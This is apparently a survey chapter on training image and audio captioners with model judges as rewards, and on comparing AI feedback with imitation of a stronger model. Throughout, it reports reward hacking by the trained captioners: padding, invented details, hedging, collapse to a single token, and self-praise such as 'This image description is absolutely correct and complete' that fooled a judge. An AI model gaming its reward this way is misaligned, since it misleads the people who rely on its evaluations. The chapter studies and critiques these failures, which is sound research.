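The match score came from BLIP2-ITM. Fluency was the average log-probability an ordinary language model gave the words, which favours natural sentences. A caption lost 1 point if it never reached an end marker, and 1 point for each word in a banned phrase or each repeated word, with exceptions for colours, articles and prepositions. The sums start at position $k$, so a word's total includes penalties from its own position onward but not earlier ones. In the paper's example, a caption starts with "an image of", later repeats "shirt", and then includes "is talking about". Its first word loses 7 points, while the closing "a car" loses none. Basic GRPO would give every word in the caption the same advantage.

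Dzabraev and colleagues added the list of banned phrases after seeing how the captioner behaved without it. The captioner opened captions with phrases such as "a camera shot of", which raised the match score but gave the reader no information. It added years, such as "in 1993", that nobody could have worked out from the image. It also stated what people in the picture were talking about, though it had no sound. The list grew to well over a hundred entries. It covers only the exploits that the researchers noticed, and it also penalizes some accurate descriptions, such as "blurry" for a blurry image.

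In the main result, a CLIP model searching the COCO test images with the trained captioner's text ranked the right image first 90.5% of the time. This recall was 51.7% with captions from the original BLIP-2 and 47.1% with human captions. A second version, which had a CLIP model as an extra judge and no fluency term, reached 93.2%, but one of its captions ended with "red vehicle maintenance workshop web stock".

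Recall is weak evidence for the second version because both the judge and the model used to measure recall were CLIP models. They differed in size, but a text that exploits one will often exploit the other. The 0.905 model never trained on CLIP's scores, so its result is somewhat more independent. But BLIP2-ITM and CLIP were both trained to match images with texts, which doesn't require much sensitivity to style or word order. The human captions' score of 0.471 also shows that recall measures something other than what people value in a caption.

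Dzabraev and colleagues' observations support this. Recall kept rising until about step 5,000, but after about step 700 they could no longer tell which version of the captioner was better. They also found that people may prefer captions with lower recall. They checked for grammar errors and invented details only by reading captions for random images themselves.

The project also had no control run. Training expanded a 9-word caption about someone cleaning a car to 26 words, including "the forehead of the hood", and longer captions generally give a search more text to match. A comparison with the original BLIP-2 can't separate the effect of longer, more fluent captions from the effect of judging captions against the image. Training the same captioner on the same images with a reward for length and fluency alone would have shown how much of the gain required a judge with access to the image.

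Jia, Dong and colleagues (2026) warn in *Cross-modal Identity Mapping* that direct matching scores invite reward hacking, because the models that produce them are poor at recognising how objects, attributes and relations combine. They instead use the caption to search a collection of captioned images, and reward it if the top five images resemble the original and one another. For one captioner with seven billion parameters, this raised the share of objects in human descriptions that its captions covered from 62% to 72%, while the share of objects in its captions that matched the human descriptions stayed at 81%. The human descriptions played no part in the reward, so this is a more independent check than recall under CLIP.

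### VCap: a judge that writes three marks

Newer judges are general-purpose models that can follow instructions and explain their scores. In *VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), such a judge receives the image, the policy's caption and a reference caption. It lists the problems it finds and gives whole-number marks from 0 to 10 for correctness, completeness and text quality. The reward is the sum of these marks weighted by 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01, so marks of 8, 6 and 9 give 0.40 + 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.73. The policy has eight billion parameters and trains with GRPO on about 29,000 images.

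The judge uses the reference caption as a guide to what to check, not as an ideal answer. If the reference disagrees with the caption being scored, the judge goes by the image. In the first round, the untrained policy writes the references. The second round restarts from the untrained policy and uses references written by the captioner trained in the first round.

Lu and colleagues argue that even a weak reference can train a captioner that surpasses it. Suppose an image contains $N$ facts, of which the reference mentions $m$, while the policy's caption gets $c$ right and makes $e$ errors. If all of these fall at random among the $N$ facts, the chance that the caption covers everything in the reference, and the chance that none of its errors concerns something the reference mentions, are

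$$P_{\text{complete}} = \prod_{i=0}^{m-1}\frac{c-i}{N-i}, \qquad P_{\text{no clash}} = \prod_{j=0}^{e-1}\frac{N-m-j}{N-j}$$

These are hypergeometric probabilities, like those for drawing cards without putting them back. If the reference includes two of ten facts, a caption that gets six right covers both with probability 6/10 × 5/9, or 33%, and one that gets eight right does so with probability 62%. A caption with two errors avoids contradicting the reference with probability 8/10 × 7/9, also 62%, and a caption without errors never contradicts it. Whatever the size of the reference, both probabilities are highest when the caption includes every fact and makes no errors, so a shorter reference weakens the incentive to write such a caption but doesn't remove it.

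The formula applies to an idealised reward rather than the judge's marks used in training. It also assumes that the reference mentions facts at random, but a captioner is far more likely to mention a large tree than a vent on the wall behind it. Lu and colleagues criticise question-based rewards for this bias towards obvious facts. The first references come from the untrained policy, so they will tend to omit what it overlooks.

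Lu and colleagues give neither the judge's name nor its size, so it is also unclear whether the judge is stronger than the policy. They did run controls in which they withheld information from the judge. The table shows average scores on two automatic captioning benchmarks after the first round.

| What the judge saw besides the policy's caption | CapMAS | DecapBench |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 77.9 | 69.2 |
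| Image and reference | 81.5 | 73.3 |
| Reference only | 81.0 | 71.7 |
| Image only | 77.7 | 69.5 |

A judge given only the image, as in the simplest form of the method, produced almost no improvement. A judge given only the reference produced most of the gain, although it couldn't check facts against the image and could only reward agreement with a caption from the untrained policy. Perhaps this works because a true detail is more likely than an invented one to appear in two separate captions. Much of the gain doesn't seem to depend on the judge being better than the captioner at interpreting images.

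After the second round, the CapMAS average reached 83.5, above GPT-5.4's 81.4. Because models score this benchmark, Lu and colleagues also had people check captions for 500 images. A model with 235 billion parameters flagged possible omissions and errors, and annotators confirmed or rejected them. They confirmed 4,137 omissions for VCap, the fewest of five captioners, and 7,997 for GPT-5.4. VCap had 494 confirmed errors, compared with 996 for GPT-5.4 and 442 for ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro, which had the fewest.

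But VCap's captions averaged 1,511 words, while the other four models averaged between 351 and 497. A caption three or four times as long will naturally omit less, and there was no comparison at equal length. The low error count is more impressive, though the checking model found errors by comparing captions with one another, so it may have missed made-up claims about details that only VCap described. The annotators also ignored remarks about mood and atmosphere, so they didn't penalize padding of that kind. The human test didn't include the untrained policy, so it can't show how much of VCap's performance came from the training.

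In the same annotations, VCap's reward and the human rankings preferred the same caption in 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Training with a judge's reward can evidently improve benchmark scores even when the judge is fairly poor at predicting which of two good captions people would rank higher.

### An audio captioner and its human listeners

*Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences* (Hegde, Mahfuz and colleagues, 2025) compares a judge with people more directly. Its audio captioner has only about 15 million parameters. The judge is a reward model built on CLAP, the audio counterpart of CLIP. A small network, trained on several thousand human choices between two captions, takes CLAP's embeddings of the recording and the caption and returns a score between 0 and 1. The captioner learns by Rennie and colleagues' self-critical method, with this score replacing CIDEr as the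 reward.

In early runs, the captioner exploited the judge mainly by writing too much. Hegde and colleagues responded by subtracting a penalty from the score of any caption longer than an expected length of 13:

$$\text{penalty} = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{13}{L}\right)(L - 13)$$

where $L$ is the caption's length and α was 0.4 for the public dataset, AudioCaps. A caption of length 15 loses about 0.11, but one of length 20 loses 0.98, nearly the whole of the highest possible score. Two other safeguards applied to the judge. Its training discouraged extreme scores, and it included recordings paired with unrelated captions, so that it would learn to mark down fluent text about the wrong sound.

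Human listeners then chose between captions from before and after training, presented in random order. The table shows how often the trained captioner won according to the judge and according to the listeners.

| Recordings | Judge | Human listeners |
|---|---|---|
| AudioCaps, ordinary | 51.8% | 48.0% |
| AudioCaps, difficult | 59.1% | 53.9% |
| Company's own, ordinary | 64.5% | 53.4% |
| Company's own, difficult | 69.9% | 59.1% |

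The judge overstated the improvement every time, by 4 to 11 percentage points, despite the safeguards. On the ordinary AudioCaps recordings, it favoured the trained captioner, while the listeners slightly favoured the old one. Each comparison used at most a few hundred recordings, so only the listeners' 59.1% is clearly better than an even split.

Even that figure may partly reflect how the team chose the recordings. The difficult ones were those for which existing captions had failed, so a different caption had a good chance of being better whether or not training had helped. An automatic metric used to select the difficult AudioCaps recordings rose after training from 0.14 to 0.36 on those recordings but fell from 0.59 to 0.53 on the ordinary ones, which is the pattern such selection would produce. Scoring fresh captions sampled from the untrained model would have shown how much of the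 gain came from selection alone.

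## Captioners trained on questions, criteria and individual claims

A judge that gives a caption an overall score has to decide what to check and how much each fault should count. Since 2025, several projects have relieved the judge of some of these decisions by splitting the verdict into small parts, such as a multiple-choice question or a single claim about the picture. A small model can often mark these parts if a stronger model has already identified what to check.

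### Rewarding captions that answer questions

Xing and colleagues trained the captioner CapRL with a reward based on multiple-choice questions. Before training, a larger vision model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, wrote five questions for each image. A question is useless if a model can guess the answer from its wording, so a vision model with three billion parameters answered each one several times with the image and several times without it. The team kept only the questions that this model usually got right with the image and wrong without it. Training on rejected questions instead lowered the captioner's test average by 1.1 points.

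During training, a text-only model with three billion parameters sees only the caption $c$ and answers $N$ questions drawn at random from that image's set. The reward is the share it gets right:

$$R(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{answer}_k(c) = \text{key}_k\right]$$

The options are shuffled each time because the answering model tends to pick some positions over others. This bias distorts the reward when there is only one draw per caption. The trained captioner averaged 47.3 on five benchmarks with one draw and 48.4 with four. The number of different questions mattered less. Training with one question per image raised the average from 40.6 to 48.0, and using three raised it only to 48.5. The captioner is not given the questions, so it can increase its reward only by including whatever a question might cover.

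Xing and colleagues tested the captions with the Prism framework, in which a text-only model answers questions from existing benchmarks using a caption instead of the image. The table shows averages over 11 benchmarks.

| Captioner | Reward in training | Prism average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | None | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Overall score from UnifiedReward (3B) | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Overall score from Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 42.5 |
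| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Questions (CapRL) | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | None | 48.3 |

CapRL matched a model 24 times its size. It gained most where the answers are printed in the image. Its score rose from 40.2 to 64.8 on infographics and from 65.6 to 80.5 on charts, but only from 22.6 to 23.4 on one set of visual maths problems.

Of the two judges that gave overall scores, one made the captions too short and the other made them too long. UnifiedReward had learned from many image-generation captions, which are typically short. When the captioner was trained on its scores, the captions kept getting shorter until they read only ":description". The 38.4 probably comes from an earlier stage of training, because a sample caption from the tested captioner still fills a paragraph. The other judge, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, gave long captions higher scores. Given a chart from an opinion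 poll, the captioner trained with this judge described the bars and then added paragraphs about the quality of its own description, calling it "an excellent example of how to approach and describe an image". This captioner still scored 2.6 points more than the untrained model, because useless sentences barely lowered scores in this test.

The comparison favours CapRL because Prism measures almost the same thing as CapRL's reward. The answering models used in training and testing are even the same size and from the same family. False details that no question covers lower neither the reward nor the Prism score, so matching the 72-billion-parameter model's Prism score doesn't show that the captions are equally accurate.

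Other teams have since tested CapRL with measures it wasn't trained on. *CCCaption* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used CapArena, a benchmark in which a model picks the better of two captions for the same image. CapRL scored 17.6 and its starting model −6.9, on a scale where zero means as many wins as losses. When a model checked the captions' individual claims, CapRL scored 66.9 for accuracy, slightly below its starting model's 67.8. *RubiCap* (Huang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to compare CapRL's captions with the starting model's. CapRL won 59.4% of the comparisons on one collection of images but only 45.4% on another. So CapRL's captions seem to have improved on some images, but by less than the Prism scores suggest, and they probably became slightly less accurate.

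Huang and colleagues also noticed that CapRL's captions often end with a remark that the description "should provide a pure text model with sufficient information" to answer questions. The captioner trained on the Qwen judge's scores also used the phrase "a pure text model", so the phrase may come from the two models' instructions. The question reward didn't penalize CapRL's remark, because it doesn't change any answers.

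As a more practical test, Xing and colleagues trained new vision models on a million of CapRL's captions and compared them with models trained on two widely used caption collections, ShareGPT4V and DenseFusion. In the smallest setting, the CapRL-trained model averaged 59.7 on 12 benchmarks, compared with 56.7 and 57.1 for the others. CapRL kept a lead of two to three points when it captioned the same images as the rival collection. This test doesn't rely on a judge to score the captions. But it doesn't include captions from Qwen2.5-VL-3B before reinforcement learning, so it can't show how much of the lead came from that training.

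The extension to video, *CapRL++*, adds two terms to the reward:

$$R = R_{\text{answers}} + \alpha R_{\text{format}} + \beta R_{\text{length}}$$

The format term scores the timestamps in a video caption. It is the average of the share of timestamps that are valid and an order score, which is 1 if the events appear in chronological order and 0 if they don't. A timestamp is invalid if, for instance, the event ends before it starts. A caption with four timestamps in order, one of them invalid, gets 0.375 + 0.5 = 0.875. The term doesn't check whether the times match the video, but questions such as when a man first opens a blue door test that.

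The length term is 1 for captions of up to 2,048 tokens, then falls linearly to 0 at 3,072. A caption can therefore run to about three printed pages without lowering this term. The term is needed because a captioner can raise its chance of covering an answer by writing more. This shows that padding remained a concern, even though the same work describes the question reward as hard to hack.

### Adding a reward for correctness

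Tang and colleagues trained a captioner with CapRL's kind of reward and tracked the accuracy of its claims separately. Late in training, accuracy fell markedly while the reward kept rising. They attribute this to the captioner adding more and more details when the questions constrained only some of them, which would be reward hacking.

Their remedy, CCCaption, measures two things. If $B_x$ is the set of facts in the image and $B_y$ the set of claims in the caption, then

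$$\text{completeness} = \frac{|B_x \cap B_y|}{|B_x|}, \qquad \text{correctness} = \frac{|B_x \cap B_y|}{|B_y|}$$

If an image contains ten facts and a caption makes eight claims, six of them true, its completeness is 0.6 and its correctness 0.75. No one can list every fact in a photograph, so the team approximates both numbers. For completeness, four vision models with 32 to 72 billion parameters write questions about the image, and a program discards those that add too little variety, leaving about ten per image. A model with three billion parameters then tries to answer a sample of these questions from the caption. The sampling favours questions that only some captions in the group answer.

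For correctness, the system splits the caption into at most five claims, and a vision model with two billion parameters scores each one between 0 and 1 against the image. This is the same model that the captioner started from, so the check relies entirely on judging a short claim being easier than writing a full caption. The combined reward is

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{completeness}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{correctness}}$$

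Tang and colleagues set α to 0.05 because, they say, hallucinations (claims that the image doesn't support) are sparse. By the formula, completeness can then add at most 0.05 to the reward, too little to make up for one false claim in a caption of five, which lowers it by 0.19. But if hallucinations are rare, most captions in a group have similar correctness scores, and completeness can still determine which of them GRPO reinforces.

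The team also trained captioners on each reward alone. In the table, "coverage" is the share of benchmark questions that a model answered correctly from the captions, and "accuracy" is the score for how true the captions' claims are.

| Reward | Charts: coverage | Charts: accuracy | Text in images: coverage | Text in images: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 64.5 | 50.2 | 82.3 |
| Completeness only | 74.6 | 65.8 | 47.9 | 81.9 |
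| Correctness only | 71.6 | 68.1 | 40.5 | 83.6 |
| Both | 75.1 | 66.7 | 55.3 | 83.1 |

On images containing text, the correctness reward alone lowered coverage by almost ten points, as one would expect if the captioner learned to leave out anything doubtful. The completeness reward alone also lowered coverage there, which the theory doesn't predict. Using both rewards produced the best coverage on both benchmarks.

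However, accuracy over nine benchmarks improved only slightly, from 70.2 for the starting model to 70.6 for CCCaption. Both measures also closely resemble the rewards. In CapArena, where a 32-billion-parameter model compared whole captions, CCCaption scored 46.4 and its starting model 41.4.

### Criteria written for one image

RubiCap, which Huang and colleagues developed at Apple, writes a separate rubric for every training image. The preparation has three steps:

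1. Five vision models from different families describe the image. They include GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The captioner also describes it, before any training.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the image and all six captions, without the names of the five stronger models. It treats a detail as true only if at least three of the five mention it.
3. It looks for places where the captioner's text falls short of this consensus and turns each one into a criterion that a caption either meets or fails. A critical failure, such as a misidentified main subject, has a weight of 3, an important gap 2 and a minor flaw 1.

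In one example, the captioner had left out the words on a cake, so the rubric asks for "24 CARROT CAKE". During training, a text-only model with seven billion parameters reads each new caption and marks each criterion $m$ as met ($y_m = 1$) or not ($y_m = 0$). The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$R = \frac{\sum_m w_m\, y_m}{\sum_m w_m}$$

A caption that fixes a critical failure and a minor flaw but leaves an important gap earns (3 + 1)/6, or 0.67.

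The marker isn't given the image, so it can't tell when a caption mentions a cat that isn't there. The criteria cover only what the captioner got wrong before training, so the reward doesn't penalise new mistakes in what it previously got right.

Huang and colleagues used 50,000 images from PixMoCap, which has detailed human captions, and held back 500 for testing. GPT-4.1 compared each trained captioner's captions with those the same model wrote before training. The team ran the same test on captioners trained with three other rewards. For two of these, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave each caption an overall score from 0 to 10, in one case with a reference caption for comparison.

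| Reward | 2B captioner | 3B captioner | 7B captioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the human caption | 52.2% | 54.0% | 59.6% |
| Overall score | 57.2% | 64.0% | 66.2% |
| Overall score, with reference caption | 9.0% | 7.8% | 67.2% |
| Criteria (RubiCap) | 61.6% | 68.6% | 70.8% |

The two results below 10% come from captioners that learned to praise their own output instead of describing the image. On most test images, they wrote text such as "This image description is absolutely correct and complete". The judge accepted this even though it could compare the text with the reference caption and had more than twice as many parameters as the captioner. The training also lowered the three-billion-parameter model's average on nine general vision benchmarks from 77.6 to 47.3, whereas RubiCap training lowered it only to 76.1.

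The other results in the table count less against overall scores. Without the reference caption, the same judge clearly improved captioners of every size, and at seven billion parameters both captioners trained on overall scores came within five points of RubiCap. An overall score from a modest judge can evidently work, but a small change to the prompt or the captioner can make the reward disastrous. The training reward alone would not have revealed the problem.

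The seven-billion-parameter RubiCap won 67.4% of comparisons against the human captions, up from 54.0% before training. The three-billion-parameter version still lost more often than it won, with a win rate of 42.8%. Gains were smaller in a separate run on DenseFusion images, where the larger captioner beat its starting model 64.4% of the time.

In another test, GPT-5.4 ranked five captions for each image without knowing their sources. RubiCap came first more often than the human captions, its own starting model, or Qwen models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. The ranking used the formula

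$$\text{total} = \frac{\text{accuracy} + \text{completeness} + \text{clarity}}{3} - 1.5 \times \text{hallucination}$$

with each item scored out of ten. One extra point for hallucination outweighs four extra points for completeness, so the ranking strongly favours cautious captions. RubiCap had the lowest hallucination score and the highest accuracy, and it roughly matched the 72-billion-parameter model on completeness. It also came first when GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did the ranking. GPT-5 isn't an independent check, because it helped to form the consensus behind the criteria.

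The best evidence comes from recruited annotators, who compared captions from the same five sources in pairs. They preferred RubiCap's caption in 70% of the comparisons that included one, and in 61% of those against the 72-billion-parameter model. The blind spots in the reward therefore don't seem to have done serious harm in this short run, a single pass through the images. The human study didn't include captioners trained on overall scores, so the evidence that criteria work better than overall scores comes only from GPT-4.1's verdicts.

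Caption length doesn't explain the gains either. When Huang and colleagues limited captions to 100 words, a 72-billion-parameter text model answered questions roughly 12% better from RubiCap's captions than from the starting model's. The three-billion-parameter RubiCap also beat the seven-billion-parameter model without RubiCap training.

The team also compared the reward with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example captions. Training the seven-billion-parameter captioner on human captions made it do worse in comparisons against those captions, while training it on captions from Qwen2.5-VL-72B helped. In a closer comparison, the captioner rewrote its own captions to satisfy the same criteria and then trained on the rewrites. This version beat its starting model 65.8% of the time, five points less than RubiCap. At three billion parameters, the version trained on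 rewrites won 64.0% of the time and RubiCap 68.6%. The small captioner's ability limited the quality of the rewrites, so the result doesn't show how well imitating better ones would work.

Further experiments with the three-billion-parameter captioner show which parts of the method matter. The standard version's win rate ranged from 66.4% to 69.0% across five of these comparisons, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

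| Change to the method | Win rate after the change | Standard version in the same comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 72B vision model marks the criteria | 68.4% | 68.6% |
| One model describes the image instead of five | 58.2% | 67.6% |
| Same four criteria for every image | 55.6% | 67.6% |
| Criteria not limited to the captioner's failures | 63.4% | 69.0% |
| All criteria weighted equally | 64.0% | 66.4% |

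Replacing the marker with a model ten times larger that could see the image made no measurable difference. Marking a caption takes little skill when the criterion is as specific as particular words on a cake. Removing four of the five describing models lowered the score by more than nine points, so the strength of the models that prepare the criteria seems to matter much more than that of the marker. The test with fixed criteria is less informative than it looks, because those criteria covered whether the text was clear, concise, coherent and free of self-praise, but none directly covered whether it was accurate.

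### Checking each difference against the image

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) uses Gemini 3 Pro to train a much weaker captioner, which starts from Qwen3-VL-32B. The captioner first learns to imitate captions that Gemini wrote for two million images. Gemini then acts as the judge during reinforcement learning on 10,000 images.

Gemini also writes a reference caption for each image before training. During training, it receives the image, the captioner's text and the reference, and lists the differences between the two texts. It checks each difference against the image and decides whether either, both or neither text is right. Each error has a severity of 1 for style, 2 for an omission or incomplete detail, or 3 for a false claim. Gemini uses the reference only to find points to check, so the captioner isn't penalised for including a true detail that the reference lacks.

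In the default setting, the three severities have weights of 1, 1.25 and 1.6. If $D$ is the number of differences, and $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the weighted error totals of the captioner and the reference, the two possible rewards are

$$R_{\text{relative}} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{E_A - E_B}{1.6\,D}, \qquad R_{\text{actor-only}} = 1 - \frac{E_A}{1.6\,D}$$

The fraction in the relative reward stays between −1 and 1. Suppose Gemini finds four differences. The captioner made one false claim and one omission, which gives 2.85, and the reference made one omission, which gives 1.25. The relative reward is 0.5 − 0.5 × 1.6/6.4 = 0.375, and the actor-only reward is 1 − 2.85/6.4 = 0.55. If Gemini finds no differences, the caption gets a fixed neutral reward, so that a caption can't get the full reward by being too vague to dispute.

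The relative reward encourages fuller captions, while the actor-only reward encourages safer ones. Suppose the captioner adds a detail that the reference lacks. If the detail is true, the judge can record an omission by the reference, worth 1.25. If it is false, the captioner's own error total rises by 1.6. When the two captions are otherwise level, the addition raises the relative reward on average if it is more than 56% likely to be true (1.6/2.85). Under the actor-only reward, a true detail helps only by adding an error-free difference to the list. If the captioner's weighted error rate, $E_A/(1.6D)$, is currently 0.2, an extra detail must be more than 80% likely to be true to raise the reward on average, and this threshold rises as the captioner improves.

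The baselines used the same judge, captioner and images, but Gemini gave each caption an overall score from 0 to 10, either with the reference or with the image alone. The team compared the results on 160 images with human-written captions, counting hallucinations and missing facts separately. When captioners were trained on overall scores, hallucinations fell quickly, but missing facts rose and the captions became much shorter. The reward climbed fast throughout. The effect was strongest when the judge had no reference.

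The relative reward kept the number of missing facts low, while the actor-only reward steadily reduced hallucinations without a large rise in missing facts. The next table shows F1 scores on a public captioning benchmark. F1 is high only if captions are both accurate and complete.

| Captioner | Average | Number of objects | Spatial relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation only | 69.5 | 44.1 | 57.9 |
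| Overall score, image only | 65.8 | 31.1 | 55.6 |
| Overall score, with reference | 67.9 | 37.0 | 57.2 |
| Actor-only reward | 69.3 | 45.6 | 59.0 |
| Relative reward | 71.5 | 49.8 | 64.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.7 | 48.5 | 62.8 |

Training the captioner on overall scores from Gemini gave worse results than using no reinforcement learning. With the relative reward, the captioner outperformed its judge at counting objects and describing where they are, but not on average. The actor-only reward left the captioner's average almost unchanged.

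The prompt may explain part of the failure. Its instructions to Gemini were to consider coverage, but also to penalise hallucination more than omission and not to reward length by itself. A judge that follows them will favour cautious captions to some extent. The team didn't try other wordings, so it isn't clear how much of the shortening comes from overall scoring rather than from the prompt. ClaimDiff-RL also penalises a false claim more than an omission, but the developer sets the exact ratio. Changing that ratio for the relative reward moved the results in the expected direction.

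| Weights (style, omission, false claim) | Hallucinations per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

This control didn't prevent every exploit. The captioner could avoid errors by hedging, so the team instructed the judge to count vagueness as an error where the image is clear. They also multiplied the reward by about 0.9 for each hedging phrase beyond one per 90 words. Without this penalty, hedging was about twice as frequent. With every reward, performance declined after about 200 training steps, so the team used the captioners from that point.

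The evaluation depends heavily on Gemini, which wrote the imitation data and the reference captions, supplied the reward, and counted the errors on the 160 test images. Three human experts checked about 300 of its error labels and agreed with 87%, but this check does not measure how many errors Gemini missed. Another comparison suggests that it can miss many: when it assessed the same captions without the human-written text, it found 0.97 hallucinations per caption instead of 1.52, and 0.44 missing facts instead of 0.80. The prompts for the two tests also differed, so the lack of human-written text may not explain the whole gap.

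GPT-5.2's hallucination counts had a correlation of 0.65 with Gemini's for the captioner trained only by imitation, but about 0.46 for the two trained with ClaimDiff rewards. *ClaimDiff-RL* attributes the drop to subtler errors after training. The same drop would occur if the captions had adapted to the kinds of error that Gemini in particular misses.

### Where the stronger model does its work

The projects use their strongest models at different stages.

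| Project | Captioner | Strong models' work | Marks captions in training | Main judges of the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CapRL | 3B | 72B model writes questions | 3B text model | Text model answering benchmark questions |
| CCCaption | 2B | Four models of 32B to 72B write questions | 3B and 2B models | Models checking answers and claims; 32B model comparing captions |
| RubiCap | 2B to 7B | Five models describe images; Gemini 2.5 Pro writes criteria | 7B text model | GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, plus human annotators |
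| ClaimDiff-RL | 32B | Gemini 3 Pro writes references and judges every caption | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro, plus public benchmarks |

Preparing the questions or criteria beforehand is cheap. RubiCap's calls to commercial models cost about $628 for 50,000 images, and training then needed only the small marker. ClaimDiff-RL samples eight captions for each of its 10,000 images, so one pass requires 80,000 detailed judgements from Gemini. However, Gemini can find mistakes that first appear during training, which a fixed rubric can't. Huang and colleagues say that rewriting their rubrics as the captioner changes would be far more expensive.

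These experiments provide less evidence about overall scores from a stronger judge than their number suggests. CapRL's two failed judges were no larger than the captioner, and one was the model the captioner started from. RubiCap's judge was larger than the captioners that learned to praise themselves, but it was still a small model. Only ClaimDiff-RL tested overall scoring by a much stronger judge, with one judge and one wording for each version. The captioner trained on those scores wrote readable captions, without collapsing into a single word or self-praise, but the captions left more out as they made fewer false claims. A developer who measured only hallucinations would have mistaken this failure for success.

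## Judging against imitation: comparisons of two ways to learn from a stronger model

A stronger model can serve as a teacher instead of a judge, writing captions or answers that the policy learns to reproduce. Imitation is simpler than reinforcement learning, and it doesn't train the policy to please a judge. Judgements are worth the extra trouble only if they teach the policy something that examples don't. Testing this requires getting both judgements and examples from the same model, which the best-known early study of AI feedback didn't do.

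### AI judges against human judges

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model could replace the people who compare outputs. Their policy was the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2, and the judge was the large version. For each pair of responses, the judge gave the probability that each was better. They showed it every pair in both orders, because judges, especially small ones, tend to favour a response for its position. They then trained a reward model on these probabilities and used it to score the policy's outputs during training. In a parallel run, they trained the reward model on human comparisons. Human raters then ranked the policies' outputs.

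| Comparison | Win rate, summaries of Reddit posts | Win rate, helpful replies |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against the starting policy | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback against the starting policy | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 52% |
| AI feedback from a judge of the policy's size, against the starting policy | 68% | not tested |
| Direct scores from a judge of the policy's size, against the starting policy | 74% | 66% |

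On a third task, raters judged 88% of replies harmless after AI feedback, 76% after human feedback and 64% before either. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. The 2026 survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* still describes AI feedback as able to match human feedback on such tasks, but with many of the same problems.

The judge didn't have to be stronger than the policy. On summaries, the smallest PaLM 2 agreed with human preferences 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the large version. But the policy trained on the smallest model's judgements scored 68%, compared with 71% for the policy trained on the large model's, and the difference was not statistically significant.

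In the direct version, the small judge rated each output from 1 to 10 during training, without a separate reward model. Raters preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from a policy trained with a reward model and a judge of the same size. One likely reason is that a reward model learns from the starting policy's outputs and goes out of date as the policy changes. For helpful replies, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, so the gain can't have come from a stronger model's knowledge.

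The trained policies wrote longer responses, which may have swayed the raters, but they still beat the starting policy after a correction for length. On another dataset, neither human nor AI feedback brought a meaningful improvement after that correction.

None of these runs compares learning from the judge's preferences with imitating the judge's own outputs. The starting policy for summaries was trained on the summaries that came with the Reddit posts, and raters preferred the AI-feedback policy's summaries to those Reddit summaries 79% of the time. A policy trained to copy the large PaLM 2's summaries might have improved just as much.

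### The missing control

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, ran that control for chat assistants. In a common recipe of the time, the policy was first trained to copy answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained on judgements from the stronger GPT-4. An improvement in the second stage could come from the judgements, or simply from the policy's first exposure to a better model. If the second explanation is right, copying GPT-4's answers instead should produce a similar improvement without any judging.

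The experiments used about 46,000 prompts. In the feedback runs, the policy copied a teacher's answers to 10% of them, since more examples added little, and learned from judgements on the rest using direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO takes a collection of answer pairs and raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting policy. It needs no separate reward model.

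When a policy had first learned to imitate GPT-3.5, feedback from GPT-4 or Claude usually raised its win rate by more than ten percentage points. But for every base model tested, policies that only imitated the judge's own answers did as well or better. When a policy imitated GPT-4 first and then received GPT-4's feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. The test even favoured feedback, because the same model judged both the training pairs and the results, using the same prompt.

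Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with a simulated choice among 100 answers. The teacher's answers rank around the 80th percentile for quality, and the policy's start around the 40th. One policy imitates 500,000 of the teacher's answers, while another learns from 500,000 comparisons between its own answers. The imitator ends up with better answers on average, because the comparisons contain hardly any excellent answers to reinforce. A weaker KL penalty could make excellent answers more common, but it would also magnify the errors in the learned reward. If the policy already wrote some answers above the teacher's level, learning from comparisons could do better than imitation.

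Two features of the experiment probably limited what the policy could learn from the judgements. DPO used a fixed set of pairs, so the judge never evaluated the policy's answers as they changed during training. Each pair also contained one answer from the teacher. When GPT-4 was both teacher and judge, most verdicts probably favoured GPT-4's answer over a weaker model's, so the policy could learn little from them that it couldn't learn by copying GPT-4. The researchers chose such pairs because they worked better than pairs written entirely by the policy.

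Later comparisons separate what the policy learns from how it learns it. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) used the same 72-billion-parameter model as a teacher to imitate, as a judge without a checklist, and as a judge with a checklist for each instruction. It included the imitation run to "isolate the benefit of additional knowledge from the manner it is given", and it presents checklist feedback as the most effective of the three.

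*RLSR* (2025) took the same approach with human-written answers. One policy imitated them, while another was rewarded for answers whose embeddings pointed in a similar direction to theirs. The rewarded policy followed instructions better. In captioning, RubiCap's rewards also worked better than imitating captions rewritten to meet the same criteria. Sharma and colleagues' control is therefore still necessary, but their result doesn't generalise to every kind of feedback, because a policy can learn more from a reward than from examples even when both contain the same information.

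### Judgements about images

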